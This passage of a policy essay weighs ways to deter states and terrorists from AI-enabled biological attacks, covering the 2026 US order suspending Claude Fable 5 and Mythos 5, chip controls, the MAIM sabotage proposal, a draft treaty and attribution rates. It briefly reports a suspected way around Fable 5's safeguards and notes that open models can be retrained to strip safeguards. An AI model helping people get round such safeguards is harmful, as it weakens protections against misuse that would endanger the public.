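| Barring a country from hosted models | AI companies and the governments that regulate them | Hours to days | Yes, though some customers won't come back | Businesses, hospitals and students there, and perhaps users elsewhere |
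| Cutting off cloud computing | Cloud companies and their governments | Days | Mostly, if customers can recover their data | Anyone whose services run on those computers |
| Stopping chip sales | Countries that design chips, make them or build the machinery | Months to years, because installed chips keep working | Yes, but the target may have built its own industry by then | Chipmakers and civilian buyers |
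| Disabling a data centre | Its owner, anyone with a remote switch, or an attacker | Minutes to weeks | Easily after a switch-off, slowly after a bombing | Everyone who relies on it, and staff if the attack is physical |

Closing an account is the quickest response, but it is hardly a penalty for a state, because a government scientist can open another account or use a different company's model.

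### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can cut foreigners off from AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company turned both models off for every customer that day. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no time to work out its users' nationalities.

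On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than a hundred companies and some government agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. The cut-off was fast and reversible, but it also took Fable 5 away from Americans, who were not its target. An order against one country might affect fewer bystanders, since a company can block connections from a country more easily than it can verify users' nationality. Users can disguise their location, though, as some researchers in Anthropic's biological cases did. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls would make a narrower order easier to carry out.

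The order was almost the opposite of a pre-declared consequence, because nobody had announced what would trigger it, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a clear legal process based on technical facts. It had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but a foreign government that lost access without knowing why would have the same complaint, and would not know how to get access back.

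The conditions for lifting the controls became clear only at the end. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. A coalition could make the same arrangement with a country, provided it published the conditions first.

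Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI of its own. Each time a government cuts off access, other customers have more reason to find suppliers it doesn't control, which weakens its next threat. The order also responded to a suspected weakness in a product, not to misuse by a foreign state, so it isn't evidence that losing access would deter a state from misuse.

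### Other suppliers and open models

A government that loses one AI model may soon find another. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had apparently alarmed Washington. At the US government's request, OpenAI released its newer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers during the cut-off, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). So Washington can restrain several American suppliers at once, but it cannot give orders to Chinese ones.

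Suppose a country would lose 4 units a month without advanced AI and would gain 10 units from a weapons programme. A year-long cut-off would take away 48 units, so it would deter the country if the country were sure it would follow. But if a rival supplier offers a model that is 90% as useful, the loss falls to 0.4 a month, or 4.8 in a year, and the threat fails even though everyone believes it. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States in AI. A country that switched to a Chinese model would lose some quality, but probably not enough to make it give up something it badly wanted.

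A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy and forbid further downloads, but nobody can recall the copies on other people's computers. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Restricting chips does little to solve this problem, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about 20 years to train it at half their top speed, but a single H100 can run the finished model.

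Chip restrictions are much better at keeping a country from building leading AI. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, more than quadrupling each year. If a country with 10% of that capacity could buy no more chips while everyone else kept up this pace, its share would fall below 3% after one year and below 1% after two. That would worry a government with ambitions in AI, but a small biological design project could continue with the chips the country already had.

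In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose controlling chips after sale by having them check their location and stop working if someone moves them without permission, or by requiring regular authorisation to keep them running. An authorisation that expires would work like snapback. But Scher and colleagues note that current chips lack tracking software, that owners could decline to install it, and that a determined state could probably defeat it. A government that fears a kill switch might also pay more for chips without one.

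### The proposal for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is better known for a more forceful idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the paper, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate every other state, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project that seemed close to success. If each government expects this, none should try to race ahead.

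The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, since its purpose is to make the project fail. It also works through a series of steps:

1. Spying on the rival's AI projects.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
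4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other so that a rival does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. A government has less reason to attack a project it can see is harmless.

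### Can rivals see the danger in time?

A government can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows that the project exists and how far it has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are calculating. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might hide projects underground or spread them over many sites.

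Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but must make a believable threat before it can get them.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Frightened governments might attack on bad information anyway, the paper argues, so it is better to start building ways to check. The danger does exist without MAIM, but that does not answer the charge of circularity. Ordinary spying may provide enough information to start with, though it is a weak basis for bombing a building.

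The threshold for an attack is also unclear. AI improves in small steps, so Wildeford and Delaney expect a rival to struggle to decide which step should trigger an attack. Hendrycks proposes setting the threshold at a large fleet of AI systems that does AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. It argues for an earlier threshold, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

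Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts give months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. That example is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. And a government that misreads a vague threshold on AI may not learn of its mistake until its data centres are attacked.

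### Would sabotage deter or provoke?

Sabotage may delay a project without stopping it. Engineers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy and rebuild a destroyed data centre elsewhere. *Refining MAIM* estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the AI war games the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither managed to halt the other's.

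The prize may also be too large for the threat of failure to deter anyone. Suppose a government would gain 100 units from superintelligence and would lose an investment of 5 if sabotage stopped the project. Racing is worthwhile on average unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 95%. If the saboteurs also inflicted 50 units of wider damage whenever they stopped the project, racing would stop being worthwhile at about 65%. But the threat would then rely on punishing the government as well as stopping its project, and carrying it out could start a war.

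Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least learn how determined it was.

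The target can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, which might deter China from sabotaging an American project. If China promised to sabotage any American bid for superintelligence while the United States promised, as Gekker and colleagues recommend, to punish attacks on its AI, the two promises would conflict, and either one government would have to break its promise or both would have to carry out their threats.

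Researchers at RAND have suggested less aggressive approaches. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient so that attacking it would achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, warn against protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurances instead of threats of preventive war.

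### A draft treaty that permits attacks

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty to stop anyone building superintelligence until it is safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict research and keep all large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will to agree to such a treaty.

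Article XI sets out what happens when one member suspects another. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaint can go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

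Article XII defines those actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them when it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is building superintelligence or is about to start. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member must first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, though it may wait until security permits. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action.

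Article XII does not require the Council to find a violation before a member attacks. The Council works by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. A dispute between them could easily end in deadlock, leaving each to judge whether its own evidence justified an attack. The attacker could presumably also block a critical review of its attack. Scher and colleagues hope the treaty's short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but accept that no treaty can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it.

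They state all this openly because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and think it works better when everyone knows what to expect. Treaties often leave such threats unspoken. Writing the threats down also let them set limits, such as a ban on using Protective Actions to seize territory or change a government. A country that withdrew from the treaty or never joined would still face attack if it pursued superintelligence. But a country outside the treaty would not have promised to refrain from retaliating, and the UN Charter's limits on force would still protect it.

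### Would shared fear make penalties unnecessary?

Some arguments about superintelligence imply that a ban would need little enforcement, because a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to break their treaty "illusory", since everyone would lose a race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise argue that racing to build AI that matches humans at all mental tasks is in nobody's interest.

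They start from the table that supporters of a race have in mind. Two states get 3 units each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does. But those figures leave out the risk of a disaster that harms both. Suppose the disaster would cost each state 10 units, with a 10% chance if one state races and a 20% chance if both do. A state's average results then look like this:

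| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | −1 |
| It races | 2.6 | −0.4 |

A state should now hold back if it expects the other to, even without any threat of punishment, but it should race if it expects the other to race. Fear therefore reduces the need for penalties more than the need for inspections, because each state still has to know what the other is doing. Both states also have to share the fear, because a government that put the risk from racing alone at 5% would expect 3.3 units from doing so, and would race.

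Anthropic is less hopeful. In a report that Goldstein quotes, it says that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead. Scher and colleagues also keep military action in their treaty for use against governments that wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them. And fear did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly expanding its biological weapons programme after signing the ban on such weapons.

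### What would work against biological weapons

MAIM and the draft treaty are meant to stop states from building very powerful AI, so neither is designed to punish a state for misusing the AI it already has. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a government could use one to design a germ and break the Biological Weapons Convention without exceeding any of the treaty's computing limits.

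Sabotage is also a poor match for the offence. Wrecking a data centre would not destroy a germ in a freezer or a design on a laptop. By the time investigators had proved that a weapons programme existed, AI might have finished its part of the work. Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity, but a biological laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. Sabotage could also do considerable harm to other people, because the same AI can serve military and civilian purposes, as *AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out.

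The treaty's inspection rules would be more useful. A laboratory can remove evidence quickly, so a coalition could copy the rule that lets officials watch the exits while inspectors wait to enter. This would work only in countries that had agreed to it. Another rule treats any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so investigators don't have to prove intent. Applying that rule to ordinary work on dangerous germs would condemn vaccine researchers. A coalition could more safely apply it to a narrower case, such as a high-security laboratory that a government had promised to declare but kept secret.

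Among the penalties specific to AI, suspending a named institution's hosted access looks the most practical. It is quick and reversible, and it spares most of the country's population. But it would do little to hinder a weapons programme that could use an open model, and investigators might lose a source of evidence. While a researcher under suspicion uses a hosted model, the company can see the questions and limit the answers. Once the account closes, the researcher may move to a downloaded model that nobody else can monitor. Before an institution loses access, the company should therefore preserve its records, and investigators should decide whether they would learn more by leaving the account open under tight limits.

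## Can declared consequences deter terrorists and lone attackers?

Sanctions, chip bans and inspections put pressure on governments, but a terrorist group or a lone scientist may not care what happens to a government. Someone who wants credit for an attack isn't deterred by a high chance of identification (p in the deterrence formula). Someone who expects to die has little left to lose, so the harm from any penalty (C) is small. A group with no territory has no trade to cut off and no airline to ground, so a coalition may have trouble finding anything to punish.

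### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. From 1990 to 1995, it tried to make biological weapons. In the collection that Paxton and Yassif introduce, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the group had money, equipment and members with scientific training, yet failed at every stage. Its legal status as a religion helped keep the police away.

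Aum did make the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 the group used it to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto, and the police at first suspected an innocent resident. In March 1995 the group released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people, apparently to disrupt police raids that Asahara expected. The prospect of punishment therefore seems to have hastened the attack. Aum had land, businesses and its legal status to lose, but these mattered less to a leader who expected the apocalypse.

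Whoever posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001 wanted to stay hidden. The notes carried the date of the 9/11 attacks and praised Allah, which suggested that Islamist terrorists had sent them. Investigators spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, an American scientist whom the government later cleared and compensated. They then turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and in 2010 the FBI concluded that he had acted alone. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent, and a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the question.

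If Ivins was the attacker, as the FBI concluded, a strong belief that investigators would find him might have stopped him, because he had a career and a family to lose. Probably nothing except failure would have stopped Asahara. A threat against foreign governments would have been useless in both cases, because each attacker lived in the country he attacked.

### Threatening those who help

Other groups do depend on foreign governments, which usually have something to lose. In May 2006, American officials discussed warning countries that the United States would hold them responsible if terrorists used their nuclear material in an attack. The meeting reached no conclusion, according to Boese's *U.S. Issues Broad Threat to WMD Accomplices*. After North Korea tested a nuclear bomb that October, the administration issued a warning to that country and, within two years, extended it to everyone.

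| Date and speaker | Who faced the threat | Which acts it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006, President George W. Bush | North Korea | Transferring nuclear weapons or material to any state or group |
| February 2008, National Security Adviser Stephen Hadley | Any state, terrorist group or other non-state actor | Helping terrorists to get or use weapons of mass destruction, including with money, expertise or shelter |
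| May 2008, Hadley again, to about 80 governments | The same, plus individuals | The same |
| October 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates | The same as in May | The same |

Bush (2006), in *President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test*, promised to hold North Korea "fully accountable". Hadley (2008), in *Remarks by the National Security Advisor, Stephen Hadley*, and Gates (2008), in *Nuclear Weapons and Deterrence in the 21st Century*, used the same phrase. According to Satellite Today's *United States Needs Cheap, Quickly Orbited Satellites To Replace Those Lost* (2008), Gates added that the United States was developing ways to trace nuclear material to its source, to "add teeth" to the policy.

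Nobody specified what being held accountable would involve. When Boese asked, the State Department listed diplomacy, seizure of funds, military action and "overwhelming force", but would not say whether that included nuclear weapons. The former South African negotiator Jean du Preez asked what the United States would do if an al-Qaeda cell in Italy or South Africa had planned the attack. Others asked about Russia. A former American security official had warned in 2006 that "a declaratory policy you can't carry out is the worst thing imaginable".

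In April 2008, American intelligence officials said North Korea had helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. That October, the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism as part of a nuclear negotiation. Bush had not strictly broken his promise, because much of the help came before his warning and was for a reactor rather than a bomb. But the episode gave other governments little evidence of American resolve.

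The Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan, had received a more exact threat in October 1999, when the Security Council gave them a month to hand over Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, or face a flight ban and an asset freeze. They refused, and the sanctions began on schedule. The threat was clear and credible but too mild to sway a government that only three countries recognised and that had little foreign business to lose. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the Taliban. But they regained power in 2021, and a year later an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in Kabul.

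Hadley thought some terrorists could be deterred more directly. He argued that many want ordinary believers to see their cause as legitimate, so public debate about the morality of mass killing might restrain them. This could work on a movement that needs recruits, but probably not on someone like Asahara, whose followers had already accepted his teachings.

### How often do investigators find the sponsor?

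A threat to punish states that sponsor terrorists depends on identifying those states. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) asked whether a government could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous. They reasoned that a leader who didn't fear retaliation would attack directly, so working through terrorists makes sense only for a leader who expects to stay anonymous.

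No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press used records of non-nuclear terrorist attacks. Investigators traced about 40% of attacks with no more than four deaths to a perpetrator, and 73% of those with more than 100, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). They traced 36 of the 37 attacks (97%) that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

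These figures measure how often investigators identified the group. Lieber and Press inferred the sponsor by elimination. Few terrorist groups have a state sponsor, most of those have only one, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only country that sponsored terrorism and had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. Iran may now belong on that list, since it has enriched uranium almost to weapons grade.

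Groups that announce their attacks inflate the attribution rate, and a state that wanted to hide its involvement would avoid such groups. Press partly answers this objection in a discussion below Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, where he points out that American investigators had identified al-Qaeda as responsible for 9/11 well before it claimed credit. He credits intercepted messages, informants and help from allies more than laboratory forensics. When a reader asked whether a government could escape by blaming a rogue commander, Press replied that a leader would have to bet his life on the mercy of an enemy who had just suffered a nuclear attack.

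A threat of retaliation can persuade a government not to give terrorists a bomb, but it can't stop a theft the government doesn't know about. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks terrorists are more likely to steal nuclear material than to receive it from a government. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds that the supplier might be an individual, such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

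### Would the result hold for a germ?

Lieber and Press's high attribution rates come from attacks that everyone knew were attacks, but an outbreak might look natural for weeks, or might never be recognized as an attack. Their short list of suspects also doesn't carry over to biological attacks, because a group can work on germs without any state's help, and many dangerous germs occur in nature.

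A sponsor's chance of exposure is the chance that investigators recognise an attack, multiplied by their chances of then finding the group and the sponsor. Suppose these chances are 100%, 97% and 95% for a nuclear attack, and 70%, 73% and 50% for a biological one. The sponsor's chance of exposure is then 92% in the nuclear case and 26% in the biological case. Suppose also that the sponsor would gain 30 units from either attack and, if exposed, expects a 50% chance of a response that would lose it 100 units. Its expected penalty is 46 units in the nuclear case and 13 in the biological case, so the same threat deters only the nuclear attack. Only the 97% and 73% come from the study, but a modest weakness at each step is enough to produce the gap.

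If an attacker used a hosted AI model, investigators could recover some of what they lose, because the company may have a record of who asked for help. Suppose a search of 10 million accounts picks out the attacker and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. The police then have the attacker's name among about 1,000 innocent ones, which proves nothing about any one person but gives them a list of leads. If they check that list against DNA orders that match one innocent person in 100, about ten innocent names remain. The search would fail if the attacker had used a false identity or the company had kept no records.

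An open model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no such list. It also has no sponsor in Lieber and Press's sense. Nuclear material has a limited number of owners, and its composition can indicate its source. A published model may have millions of copies, and investigators could not normally tell from a germ which model someone had consulted. Even if they found the model on a suspect's laptop, its developer would have released it to everyone rather than chosen to arm the attacker.

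### Is it fair to punish negligence?

Some writers would punish governments for carelessness as well as for deliberately helping terrorists. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose nuclear material terrorists had used. The terrorists themselves may be dead or in hiding, but the state that failed to guard its material is easy to find and can improve its security.

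Under international law, a state is not normally responsible for what private people do unless it directed or controlled them, but it may be responsible for breaking its own duty to prevent harm. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had not committed the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to try to prevent it. The court awarded Bosnia no compensation for that failure, because nobody had shown that Serbia's efforts would have prevented the killings. By the same reasoning, a government that failed to inspect a laboratory could be at fault without incurring the penalty for a biological attack.

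A strict negligence doctrine would give absurd results in the two earlier cases. Japan failed to stop Aum, but it was also Aum's victim. If the FBI was right, the anthrax in the letters came from an American military laboratory, so a foreign victim could have claimed the right to retaliate against the United States. The same could happen with AI, because many of the most capable models are American.

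Strict punishment can also make everyone less safe by discouraging governments from reporting problems. Suppose a government discovers that a dangerous germ is missing. If it reports the loss, it faces a penalty of 20 units. If it keeps quiet and the germ is traced to it, the penalty is 100, but it thinks the chance of that is only 15%, so the expected penalty is 15. It keeps quiet, and other countries lose the chance to prepare. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* describes a similar tension, in which too much emphasis on punishment can weaken a state's incentive to cooperate in keeping weapons away from terrorists.

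A fairer rule would depend on what the government knew and what it could do. A state that knowingly armed a group would face the same penalty as if it had attacked directly. One that ignored a specific warning about a group on its territory would face sanctions until it acted. A poor country with weak laboratory security would first get money and training, and would face a penalty only if it refused them. Resolution 1540 already requires states to control dangerous materials, so a coalition could tie these responses to duties that governments have accepted.

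### Making an attack fail

Denial can work against attackers whom no threat would deter, because even someone who welcomes death needs materials, working equipment and a population he can infect. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that deterrence by punishment and by denial are both "increasingly insufficient" as AI and cheaper biotechnology spread dangerous abilities more widely. Their alternative, deterrence by resilience, adds faster recovery to the usual defences, though many of their recommendations would still count as denial.

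| Measure | What Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Required biological testing before release, then monitoring for misuse and incident reports | Nobody can monitor a downloaded open model |
| DNA screening | Required checks on customers and on what ordered sequences do, with controls on machines that print DNA in the laboratory | Suppliers in countries without such rules |
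| Disease detection | A national system that tests wastewater and can spot unknown germs | It can't protect the first victims |
| Medical preparedness | Stocks of protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the main virus families, and factories on standby | A new germ may still take months to counter |

They also propose a fund that would release emergency money automatically when monitoring detects a threat. Like Panjabi's bird flu trigger, the fund would provide help rather than impose a penalty.

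The effects of independent defences multiply, like the terms of the deterrence formula. If an attacker has a 10% chance of success and three independent measures each halve it, the chance falls to 1.25%. This is true even if he doesn't believe in the measures or know about them.

Declared penalties can also do most against private attackers when they apply to suppliers. A DNA company has a licence and a reputation to lose, even if a customer planning an attack is willing to die. Governments could announce fines for suppliers that skip safety checks, and a coalition could restrict trade in laboratory equipment with countries that refuse to require them. Kaelber thinks AI will keep reducing the size of the team needed to alter a virus, but that attackers will still need the biology supply chain. That makes suppliers a better target for regulation than chatbots alone. In *A roadmap for safeguarding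 against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), a researcher who led a RAND study with nine such measures says that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", so there may still be time to put the checks in place.

### Can boasting about defences backfire?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that boasting of readiness while defences are weak may attract attackers. She argues that a credible defence needs rapid detection, a public health system that can endure a long emergency, quick production of medicines, good coordination and public cooperation. The COVID-19 pandemic showed that the United States lacked these. In 2024, officials said they could produce 125 million doses of bird flu vaccine within 130 days, but at two doses each, that would cover less than a fifth of Americans. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports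 that many experts consider the United States more exposed to biological threats than ever.

She also argues that rivals may mistake a government's defensive work for a weapons programme, especially if the military runs it. She would rather persuade would-be attackers that biological weapons are too difficult to be worth attempting. Soviet scientists at one laboratory needed five years to learn to produce an existing weapon, even with help from its designers. Aum's failure is consistent with this difficulty.

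Her best evidence about terrorists' motives only partly supports her objection. In 1999 al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying such weapons were easy to make and hard to defend against. That is a good reason for officials to stop publicizing their vulnerabilities, but it does not show that a claim of strength attracted anyone.

Her alternative also depends on the weapons staying difficult to make. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, AI gave measurable help to people with modest scientific backgrounds. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that such help can replace years of laboratory practice, and a better written answer doesn't show that someone could make a working weapon. But AI could increase the risk without removing the barrier entirely. According to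 Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the skill to do it. Suppose one person in a million has the motive and one in 100,000 has the skill, with no link between the two. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number with both is 0.08. If AI raised the share with the skill to one in 1,000, the expected number would be 8.

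The best reply to her is to build the defences without exaggerating them, and she accepts much of this. She supports better detection and preparedness, as long as a civilian health agency runs them, because they would also save lives in natural outbreaks. Officials can truthfully announce that suppliers check DNA orders and that the police follow up suspicious ones, without claiming that the country is ready for a pandemic.
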